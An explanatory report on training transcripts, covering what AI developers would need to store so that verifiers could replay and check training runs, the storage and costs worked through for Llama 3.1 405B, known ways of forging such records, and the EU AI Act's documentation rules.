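# Training transcripts: what AI developers would need to record, and how the record can be checked without revealing it

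## What is a training transcript, and what could it prove?

A training transcript is a record of how an AI model was trained. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings of the run, and copies of the model saved along the way. EleutherAI, a research group, published the saved copies and exact data order of its Pythia language models, but most commercial developers keep their transcripts secret. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that customers and regulators therefore take a developer's account of its training data largely on trust. With a transcript, a verifier (a regulator, an auditor or another state) could test that account.

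### One step of training

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Large models have billions of them. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the training program takes a batch, which is a small set of examples from the data, runs the network on it, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right ones. Then it computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Moving each weight slightly in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the basic rule as

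$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}$ for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 0.2 becomes 0.48. Because the gradient is an average, two examples with gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 produce this change, and so do two quite different examples with gradients of 0 and 0.4. That coincidence will matter later.

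A run repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Even the small language model that Choi and colleagues trained for their experiments took 18,000 steps, each on 491,520 tokens (pieces of words).

Large models usually need a more complex rule than the one above. Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and use them to compute the next change. These averages are the optimiser state. A training step then takes the weights, the optimiser state and the batch, and returns new weights and a new state. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds its checking method on this description. Resuming training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment, therefore also requires the optimiser state and the batches that come next. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) stores the optimiser state and the batch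 order with the weights.

The remaining ingredients are the hyperparameters, or settings of the run: the network's architecture, the learning rate, the batch size, and the random seeds. A seed is a short number from which a generator computes a long series of random-looking values, used, for example, to set the starting weights or shuffle the data. The same seed always gives the same series, so short stretches of training can be repeated with only small rounding differences.

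The last two tools, hash functions and commitments, come from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset has made a commitment. The data stay secret, but if the developer later shows a file, anyone can hash it and check whether it is the same one. Jia and colleagues already relied on this for private datasets. The developer publishes hashes of the training data immediately and reveals the data only when someone asks for a check, so a dishonest developer can't invent a suitable dataset in the meantime. A commitment doesn't show that the file is true, because a developer can also commit to a false one.

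### Settings, data, checkpoints

The definition of the transcript comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring the chips that train large models. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) It reads

$$\mathbb{T} = \{\mathbb{M}, \mathbb{D}, \mathbb{W}\}$$

$\mathbb{M}$ is all the information, other than the data, needed to repeat the run, such as the hyperparameters, random seed and loss function. $\mathbb{D}$ is the training batches in order. $\mathbb{W}$ is the collection of checkpoints, which should include the optimiser state if there is one. Choi and colleagues add that $\mathbb{M}$ may also have to describe the software and hardware.

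Shavit wanted something like nuclear inspections for AI. Inspectors of uranium plants have to deal with centrifuges that can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors of data centres would have a similar problem, because a harmless model and a dangerous one may run on the same chips and differ only in code and data. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The snapshot is millions of numbers that mean nothing by themselves, so the inspector also needs the training transcript, which is a record of the data, the order and the settings that produced them.

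That is why Shavit describes the transcript as provenance. The word more often refers to data, as in the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), which uses it to mean tracking the origins of a model's data sources. Here it means the origin of the weights. The idea has some force because the weights could not match by chance. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a piece of a network with a million weights has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, and the settings and the data sequence determine the actual value almost completely.

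### From ownership to oversight

Jia and colleagues first proposed recording training as a way to settle who owns a model if it is stolen. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), their plain-language account of the work, compares a model to a car, which belongs to whoever spent the money on it. Whoever trained a model spent computing power on it and has the intermediate weights, which a thief lacks and nobody can guess from the finished model. A "proof-of-learning" is a log of those weights and the data and settings used to produce them, which a judge can check by recomputing parts of it. The same log would let a company check work that it had farmed out to untrusted computers.

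Jia and colleagues require that checking a log take no more computation than training, and that faking one take at least as much. They assume the faker is a thief who has the finished weights, the architecture and the dataset, but not the random choices made during the run. Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers soon broke the second condition by constructing logs that passed the check with less computation than honest training.

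Shavit's version, "proof-of-training-transcript", addresses a different cheat, a developer who did train the model but lies about how. This developer has the true transcript and can start from it when composing a false one. Expense is also less of a deterrent. A thief gains nothing by stealing a model if faking the transcript costs as much as the original training run, but a developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to spend that much again. Shavit therefore asks for a procedure in which the verifier accepts a true transcript with high probability, and no method that runs in less than some chosen time $F$ can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that the verifier would also accept. The larger $F$ is, the less practical evasion becomes. Shavit stated this problem but did not solve it.

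In the same year, Choi and colleagues took up a narrower problem, "proof-of-training-data", in which the verifier wants to confirm what data was used, but not necessarily every training setting. The definition assumes as strong an opponent as before, one who may cheat in any computationally feasible way. They propose a set of tests but acknowledge that these are heuristics without a proof of security.

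### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi and colleagues define two conditions that a transcript should meet. A transcript is faithful if running it produces the recorded checkpoints. It is unique if the developer cannot feasibly find a second faithful transcript that uses different data and produces the same final weights. A verifier can test faithfulness by replaying parts of the run from the recorded checkpoints.

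Faithfulness alone proves little. Suppose a developer spends three months training a model on forbidden data and ends with the weights $W^*$. The developer then reports that $W^*$ was the random starting point, $W_0 = W^*$, and that no training had taken place yet. This record cannot fail a replay because it contains no steps to check. Both 2023 papers mention this case. Jia and colleagues had earlier described a milder form, in which a thief trains a stolen model for a few more steps and passes off the stolen weights as a "lucky" initialisation. They proposed a statistical test of whether the starting weights fit the claimed random distribution and, for a model built on an earlier model, a proof for the earlier one as well. But the test is loose, since according to Choi and colleagues an attacker can pick a start that looks random and is still close to the target. A firmer rule is to make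 every run begin from weights that a public generator computes from a short seed, so that the developer has very little freedom to choose them.

A subtler way to cheat is to keep the real checkpoints but misreport the data. Each update depends on the batch's average gradient, so two batches with nearly the same average produce nearly the same update, and a developer could report an innocent batch in place of the real one. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that such substitutions work on standard models and datasets, up to a small error per step. The paper addressed the right to have one's data removed from a model, and concluded that even a complete record of the weights during training cannot formally prove that a given example was absent.

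In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the error in these substitutes with the rounding noise that appears when someone honestly recomputes a step. They tested several kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. The substitutes that existing attacks produce are off by more than the noise, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of the noise will detect them. Suliman and colleagues also suspect, but have not proved, that finding an exact substitute among valid data (such as images with legal pixel values) may be computationally infeasible.

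This has some mathematical support. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) considers all the data points whose gradient matches a given one to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Under mild assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 100, a tolerance ten times tighter cuts the bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. This makes an accidental match all but impossible, but it is less decisive against a forger, who searches for a match instead of drawing data at random. Dixit and colleagues answer that the forger's data would look odd, and that a statistical test of the reported batches could detect it. Nobody has proved uniqueness for large models, so for now it rests on restrictions on how a run may start and proceed, and on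 the failure of the known attacks.

### A cheat who does not want to be caught

Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, assumes that the developer is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain by breaking the rules but does so only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier therefore only has to make cheating risky enough to deter the developer, not impossible, which is why checking a sample can be sufficient. Shavit would treat an open refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. Shavit also thinks secrecy helps the verifier, because the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow. The verifier can keep some tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods.

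The assumption fits a company that fears fines and lost customers better than it fits a government that thinks a finished model is worth the scandal of being caught.

### Which claims a transcript could support

If the transcript is true, a verifier can learn a lot from it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a verifier can check "practically all properties of a training run" by re-running parts of it, and Shavit lists the main properties.

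- **Total computing power.** This follows from the size of the network and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, close to the $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ in Shavit's paper.
- **Kinds of data**, for example whether a language model's text included code for breaking into computers.
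- **Method**, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts earn rewards.
- **Benchmark scores.** The final checkpoint is part of the record, so the verifier can run tests on it, or first train it further on a particular task to see what it could easily become.

Rules can combine these. One of Shavit's examples would forbid a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code from scoring above a set level on some benchmark. No transcript can show whether such a rule would make anyone safer.

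The claims about data mostly concern the bulk of the dataset, not individual examples. A verifier who checks only a sample will almost certainly miss a handful of altered examples, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect copyright violations or a backdoor planted with a little extra data. Liu and Sharma's system records every update and is meant to show whether a particular text, such as a question from a public benchmark, was in the training data. They have tried it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

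No transcript, however well verified, can prove that no other run took place. A developer could hand over a flawless record of training a harmless model and train a forbidden one elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore split verification into two parts. The first is checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are accurately described and within the rules, which transcripts help with. The second is checking that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres, which requires a verifier to account for the chips. Shavit's plan connects the two parts through the snapshots, because a secret run on monitored chips would leave behind weights for which the developer has no acceptable transcript.

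*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a large secret training run is less likely if every publicly available model matches a verified run. This inference is more indirect, and it is weakest for the most dangerous models, because a state that trained a model for cyberattacks would have no reason to publish it.

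## What would a developer have to store, and how much space would it take?

A verifier can replay a segment, the training between two checkpoints, only if the transcript contains everything that affects the result. Developers of large models change the data, settings and machines during a run, so the transcript must include those changes as well as the initial dataset and settings.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training in unusual detail, including what went wrong. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

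### The data as the model saw it

The developer has to store the text as it entered the network, after all filtering and conversion into tokens. A list of sources isn't enough. Meta, for example, removed duplicate pages, deleted lines that appeared more than six times within a group of 30 million documents, and ran classifiers over the rest, including some trained on the judgements of an earlier model, Llama 2. Anyone repeating this on the same web pages would need the same groups and classifiers to get the same text. Storing the final tokens is easier, and the developer doesn't need to keep the raw pages, since a replay doesn't use them.

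The record also needs the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Meta built a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by adding 28,000 to an existing set of 100,000. With a different vocabulary, the same sentence becomes a different series of numbers, and the replay fails at the first batch. The boundaries between documents must be recorded too. Meta packed several documents into one training sequence and prevented the network from using tokens in one document to process another, so moving the boundaries changes the outputs even if the tokens stay the same.

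The name of a dataset specifies even less about what a model was trained on. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models from EleutherAI. Half were trained on the Pile, a public text collection of 334 billion tokens, but the runs stopped at 300 billion, so those models never saw some of it. The other half made about one and a half passes through a deduplicated version of 207 billion tokens. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because of the way the program packs documents.

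To replay training from step 500,000, a verifier needs to know the order in which the text was used. A shuffling seed can supply the order if the developer shuffles once and doesn't change the data afterward. But Meta changed its data during the run, raising the share of non-English text, adding mathematics and more recent web pages, and cutting back sources that had turned out to be poor. The developer can store the tokens in the order of use, including repeats, or store each sequence once and keep a list of the order in which the sequences were used. With 8,192 tokens to a sequence, Llama's run had about 1.9 billion sequences, and a list with an 8-byte number for each takes only 15 GB.

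### Seeds, code and chips

A replay that begins in the middle of the run needs the random generator's state at that point as well as the seed. The seed reproduces the starting weights only if the replay also uses the same initialisation code and settings. According to an anonymous online guide to EleutherAI's files, also called *Pythia*, the settings of the two largest models left out one initialisation value, so these models started differently from the smaller ones.

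The code includes the training program, the libraries it calls, and the kernels, which are small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. Recording the version numbers of public software is not always enough. Meta, for example, wrote its own variant of Nvidia's library for communication between chips.

The transcript must also record how the developer divided the work among the chips. Computers round after every addition, so how the numbers in a sum are grouped can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A batch gradient is a sum over thousands of sequences on many chips, and splitting the batch differently changes how that sum is grouped.

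*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an outsider's account of replaying the start of one of EleutherAI's runs, gives the straight-line distance between the replayed weights and the published ones, with each weight as a coordinate. EleutherAI had trained the model, which has 2.8 billion weights, on 64 chips, each of which processed its share of a batch in one go. The outsider had 8 or 16 chips, so each had to work through its share in several rounds and add up the gradients. The distance was 3.75 with 32 rounds, 2.72 with 16 rounds, and 2.36 with 8 rounds on twice as many chips. Changing the type of chip, the attention kernel or the library versions moved the distance by 0.03 at most. The number of rounds can't explain all of the difference, because 8 rounds on 8 larger chips still gave 2.69. But the split of the batch mattered more than anything else the outsider varied, and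 no setup reproduced the weights exactly.

Llama 3's layout changed during the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists one configuration with 8,192 chips, another with 16,384, and a third for very long texts in which 16 chips share each sequence. The developer would have to record the layout for each part of the run, unless they used one of the methods that log the rounding so that a different machine can reproduce it.

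### Settings that change on the way

Meta raised the learning rate in a straight line over the first 8,000 steps to $8 \times 10^{-5}$, then planned to lower it along a cosine curve to $8 \times 10^{-7}$ over 1.2 million steps. A verifier with the wrong learning rate moves every weight by the wrong amount, even with the right data. The record should contain the rate the program applied at each step, not only the plan. Choi and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use a lower rate than reported for a while to shrink a suspicious jump in the weights.

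The batch size also changes during training. Meta started with 4 million tokens per batch, then raised it to 8 million after training on 252 million tokens and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) collects the schedules of recent open models and finds that most raise the batch size in steps like these. The largest batch it lists has 94.4 million tokens. At least one model's developer has published no figures for its schedule.

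Even a careful published description leaves gaps that would hinder a replay. Meta writes that it lowered the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens, which is fewer than three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. Without the program's log, a reader can't tell whether the batches were much smaller at the end or the number is a misprint.

### Interruptions, repairs and averages

Over 54 days of the run, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, either for maintenance or to change the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

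After a failure, the program goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The repeated steps may give slightly different results, so the transcript has to show which attempt produced the later weights. Otherwise a verifier may compare a replay with an abandoned attempt. Operators can also respond to a sudden jump in the loss by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches. If they don't record this, every replay from that point on uses the wrong batches. Meta had few such jumps and did not need to intervene.

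Silent data corruption is worse, because a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. Meta traced six interruptions to it, but that counts only the cases Meta noticed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that a run of this size has between 100 and 1,000 such errors. A correct machine can't reproduce a faulty step, and the mismatch looks the same as tampering. An honest developer has nothing in the log to explain it. Closely spaced checkpoints at least confine the mismatch to a short stretch of the run.

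The finished model may be an average of several models rather than the output of a single training step. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the end of the pre-training run to get its final pre-trained weights. It then put the model through six rounds of further training to make it follow instructions, and at each stage averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. The transcript of such a model has to include a record of each contributing run and each averaging step. Some of the data in these rounds came from the models themselves. Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and used another model to select the best, so the developer also has to keep the generated text, which reinforcement learning makes even harder.

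### Checkpoints that can be resumed

Without checkpoints, a verifier would have to repeat the whole run from the seed, and rounding differences would grow throughout. Each checkpoint also needs to include the optimiser state, because without Adam's running averages the first updates of a replay would be wrong.

The averages take up more space than the weights. In a common arrangement, each weight needs 14 bytes: 2 for the copy that the chips calculate with, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the download page of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights. The weights alone take 39 GB. With the optimiser state, the files take 268 GB, or about 13 bytes per weight, which is close to the 14 bytes in the common arrangement.

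Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what else the program needs to resume exactly: the position in the data, the state of every random component, the kernels, the numerical precision and the order of additions. These files are small, but a replay can fail if any of them is missing.

### Adding it up

For the storage, the main unknown is the number of steps. Dividing 15.6 trillion tokens by 16 million gives 975,000, which is too low because the early batches were smaller. Following Meta's schedule, there were 63 steps with the smallest batches, about 359,000 with batches of 8 million tokens and about 796,000 with batches of 16 million. That makes roughly 1.15 million, in line with the 1.2 million for which Meta had planned the learning rate. (A terabyte, TB, is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte, PB, a thousand terabytes.)

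| What the developer keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in order | 15.6 trillion × 4 bytes | 62 TB |
| One copy of the weights | 405 billion × 2 bytes | 810 GB |
| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 405 billion × 14 bytes | 5.7 TB |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 1,150 × 5.7 TB | 6.5 PB |
| The weights at every step | 1.15 million × 810 GB | 930 PB |
| A full checkpoint at every step | 1.15 million × 5.7 TB | 6,500 PB |
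| The weights of the last 100 steps | 100 × 810 GB | 81 TB |
| Hashes of six results per layer at every step | 1.15 million × 126 × 6 × 32 bytes | 28 GB |

Checkpoints take up nearly all the space. The whole training set fits into 47 TB if each token is stored in three bytes instead of four, and three are enough to number a vocabulary of 128,000. Whether a developer can afford to store the transcript therefore depends on how often it saves checkpoints.

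The hashes in the last row come from the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At each step, the chips hash six intermediate results in each of the model's 126 layers, such as the layer's input and output. The figure of 28 GB assumes one 32-byte hash for each result over the whole batch. In Meta's later layout, 128 groups of chips each processed their own part of the batch, and separate hashes for every group would still take only 3.6 TB. By the paper's figures, the results themselves take 35 GB for 2,048 tokens, or about 270,000 PB for the whole run, which is far too much to store. The developer keeps the hashes instead, and if a verifier asks about a step, runs it again and shows that the results match. This works only if the developer has the weights to start from and can repeat the step exactly, because even nearly equal results have different hashes.

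### Keeping everything, some of it, or the last ten minutes

If a developer saved every step, a verifier could pick any step and check it immediately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's storage system for the training had a capacity of 240 PB. Saving the weights at every step would fill it almost four times, and saving full checkpoints would fill it 27 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 TB costs about \$50,000 a year. At that rate, storing the weights from every step would cost about \$570 million a year, several times the \$100 million they assume for training the model.

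Storing a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps takes less than 3% of Meta's storage. At the same rate it would cost about \$4 million a year, and slower archive storage should be a good deal cheaper. To check a single step, the verifier has to replay training from the checkpoint before it, so spacing checkpoints further apart saves storage but makes each check take more compute.

The developer probably has these checkpoints already. A step with 16 million tokens took about six seconds, assuming the usual six operations per weight per token and the chip speed Meta reports, so 1,000 steps took about 1.6 hours. Unexpected failures came about every three hours. If Meta had saved only every 1,000 steps, each failure would have destroyed 50 minutes of work on average, and the run would have lost more than a quarter of its time. Since Meta reports that over 90% of the time went into useful training,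 it must have saved considerably more often than the transcript requires. Most of the extra burden is therefore keeping old checkpoints instead of deleting them.

A rule about checkpoint spacing should count tokens or computation, not steps. If a developer trained on the same data in batches of 94.4 million tokens, the run would take only 165,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would then leave 94 billion tokens between checkpoints, compared with 16 billion in Llama's case, and the verifier would have to replay almost six times as much to check one segment.

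Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rolling window, in which the developer keeps the weights of the last 100 steps on fast drives and overwrites the oldest as training continues. This takes 81 TB, and the verifier can ask about any step in the window without waiting for a long replay. At six seconds a step, the window covers only the last ten minutes of training, so it suits a system in which the verifier sends questions during the run. For questions about the whole run, the researchers rely on full retention or on replay from permanent checkpoints. The 81 TB covers only the weights. To redo the optimiser's part of a step, the developer would also need to store Adam's averages, which brings the total to about 570 TB.

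Sparse checkpoints look like the best trade-off of the three, and the window could be added where a verifier can follow the run live. But everything in this comparison depends on replay working. If a developer kept 6.5 PB of checkpoints but lost the chip layout, the checkpoints would be of little use.

### How long to keep it

Shavit proposes that developers keep their checkpoints until the verifier has inspected them. In Shavit's worked example, the verifier wants to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The developer would then have to keep the earliest checkpoints for the length of the run, plus 30 days, plus the time the check takes. After that, the developer could delete some of them.

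Developers may need to keep the record of the first run for years, because every later version of a model starts from the pre-trained weights and a verifier may want to trace a version back to its beginnings. Disputes about data can also come up long after release. Under Shavit's plan, developers would need records of small runs too. They must be able to explain any snapshot of weights that an inspector finds on a chip, and without a transcript nobody can tell whether it belongs to a small experiment or a large run. Before training the 405B model, Meta trained a series of test models with between 40 million and 16 billion weights to find the right size. A checkpoint of the largest of these takes only 224 GB, but an active laboratory runs many such experiments and would have to keep track of them all.

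However, old transcripts lose value. Choi and colleagues point out that the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the segments. The files may last for decades, but the chips and the software that ran on them probably won't.

### What open projects publish

EleutherAI's Pythia models are the best-documented case of a public transcript. Biderman and colleagues required that anyone be able to link a checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then. For each of the 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints: the starting weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. It also published the tokenised data and a script that rebuilds each batch, so a researcher can read what the model saw at any step. For *PolyPythias*, a set of further runs with other seeds, EleutherAI published information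 about the data for each seed.

An outsider can replay a segment from this approximately, at least from the start. The anonymous guide *Pythia* reports that many optimiser files are now public too, and that the ones it sampled contain the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random generator. But the files' names and coverage are inconsistent, and the guide says exact continuation is unproven until someone replays a step and gets the same result.

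The outsider began the replay at step 0 because of a suspicion about the data. In 2024, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* had excluded the 2.8-billion-weight model from its results because the model's checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* tested whether EleutherAI had trained the "deduplicated" version of this model on the ordinary Pile by mistake. In every setup, training on the ordinary Pile came closer to the published checkpoints. In one, the distance was 2.36 with the ordinary Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated data. As a control, the outsider repeated the test on a 70-million-weight model that nobody suspected, and the deduplicated data came closer. The outsider calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" of a mix-up.

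The control run also shows how little an imperfect replay separates the right data from the wrong data. After 1,000 steps, the replay's distance from the published weights was 113 with the right data and 122 with the wrong data. A verifier who accepted 113 as rounding error would need a very precise threshold to reject 122. The two datasets overlap heavily, which makes them hard to tell apart, but a developer who wanted to hide something would choose data like that. Changes to the order of the data were even harder to detect. Over 128 steps, leaving out one stage of the shuffling moved the distance only from 3.89 to 3.93. A verifier can still compare two candidate datasets to see which fits better, but accepting or rejecting a single transcript requires a much closer replay, with the original chip layout or something equivalent to it.

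The files also had faults. The outsider found that three of the five published generations of the ordinary 2.8-billion-weight model were corrupt. In one, every checkpoint was a copy of the final weights of an earlier generation. EleutherAI has since begun to repair the files. According to the guide to the Pythia files, two small models published under the names of the ordinary versions were the deduplicated ones until February 2026, and for some early runs the label "step 1000" meant step 500. These look like honest mistakes by a group that wanted outsiders to check its work, and some of them lasted for years. A company that kept its transcript in a locked archive would have fewer people to notice such errors, and might discover them only when an inspector's replay failed. Simple tests at the time of saving would help. For instance, a program can spot identical checkpoints at once by comparing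 their hashes.

Later open projects, such as OLMo, LLM360, Marin and Apertus, have also released training code and intermediate checkpoints, along with their data or instructions for rebuilding it. For a replay, the exact tokens are much more useful than instructions, because web pages disappear and filters change. An outsider would also need the optimiser state, the position in the data and the chip layout at the chosen checkpoint. Researchers who study how a model develops can do without these, so even an extensive release may lack them.

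## What training records must developers already keep?

The EU, California and China require developers to describe their training data, and the EU also requires them to describe the training method. None of the main AI laws requires developers to keep a transcript that a verifier could replay. A developer can comply with the documentation rules and still delete every checkpoint except the last.

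### The EU's technical documentation

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 includes a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online version with amendments up to July 2026, requires developers to write technical documentation of the training and testing and keep it up to date. They must give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

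Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum that the documentation must contain. The developer must record the model's architecture and number of weights, the training methods and main design choices, and the computing power, training time and energy used. It must also give the data's type and origin, the number of data points, and how it obtained, selected and cleaned them. Models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, need extra documentation, such as evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing.

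The annex doesn't mention the order of the data, random seeds or checkpoints. For Llama 3.1 405B, the data entry could consist of a token count, a list of source types and a few paragraphs on filtering. Meta's paper is far more detailed but still doesn't give enough information to replay the training.

A regulator can still check whether the figures agree with one another. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, Llama's training took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the reported computing power should be close to that. But a dishonest developer can make false figures agree. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and a developer might want to stay below that threshold. If it reported 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, the total would be $9.7 \times 10^{24}$. It would also have to reduce the training time and energy use to match, but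 it reports those figures too. A replay of a few segments, together with a count of the steps, could expose a lie that the documentation alone would not reveal.

The Commission could tighten these requirements without a new law. Article 53 lets it set methods for measuring computing power and energy, to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", and amend Annex XI as technology develops. Parliament or the Council of member states can block such a change within three months. Requiring a hash of the training data would fit an annex about documentation. Requiring developers to store petabytes of checkpoints would be harder to justify, and they might well challenge it in court.

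### A form that must last ten years

Article 53 sets no retention period, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply does. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, where developers can enter the required information. The form covers licensing, technical specifications, datasets, computing power and energy, among other things, and signatories commit to storing it securely for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, adds that they must also protect the integrity of the documentation.

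The commitment requires developers to keep the completed form, but not the checkpoints that could confirm it. If a question arises in year eight, the developer will still have its statement of how many tokens it used, but may well have nothing to check it against.

The code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed. A developer that hasn't signed has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, and can expect more questions. Developers that release a model's weights under an open licence, with information on its architecture and use, don't need the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

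### Who sees how much

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the principle behind these rules as giving more sensitive information to a smaller audience under stricter confidentiality. The AI Office and national authorities can obtain the full technical documentation, while companies that build products on the model get a shorter version. Developers must tell these companies only three things about the training data, namely its type, its origin and how they curated it, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

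Developers, including those of open models, must publish a summary of their training content. The AI Office issued a template for it on 24 July 2025, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) reports. Among other things, large developers must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A newspaper that doesn't find its site on the list can't tell whether the developer never used its articles, used too few for the site to reach the top 10%, or left out a site it should have listed.

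An August 2026 Euractiv article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, reports that many developers had published few details about their data, or none.

*Article 78* of the Act protects trade secrets, explicitly including source code, in what developers give to the authorities. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they must secure it against intrusion and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. These limits favour checking samples. An official would have trouble showing that all 62 TB of Llama's tokens were necessary, but could much more easily defend a request for the batches of a few randomly chosen segments.

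### Powers to demand more

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request "any additional information" beyond the standard documentation that it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. That wording seems broad enough to include a seed, a data order or a checkpoint, for example if the Commission had reason to doubt the reported computing power. But developers have no duty to keep these records, so they may not exist when the Commission asks for them.

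The AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface through which programs send the model inputs and receive its outputs) or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". With this access, experts can find out what a finished model does. Source code would also give them part of what they need to replay its training. It is unclear whether "technical means" could include re-running part of the training, since the article concerns access to the model and does not mention its training data or earlier checkpoints.

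These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and Christoph writes that the higher of the two applies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their safety and security practices, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

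All of these checks rely on questionnaires. A more technical inspection would need more people than the AI Office has. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

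*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It left the documentation duties for general-purpose models unchanged, but gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. These powers apply if the same company makes both the product and the underlying model, or if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

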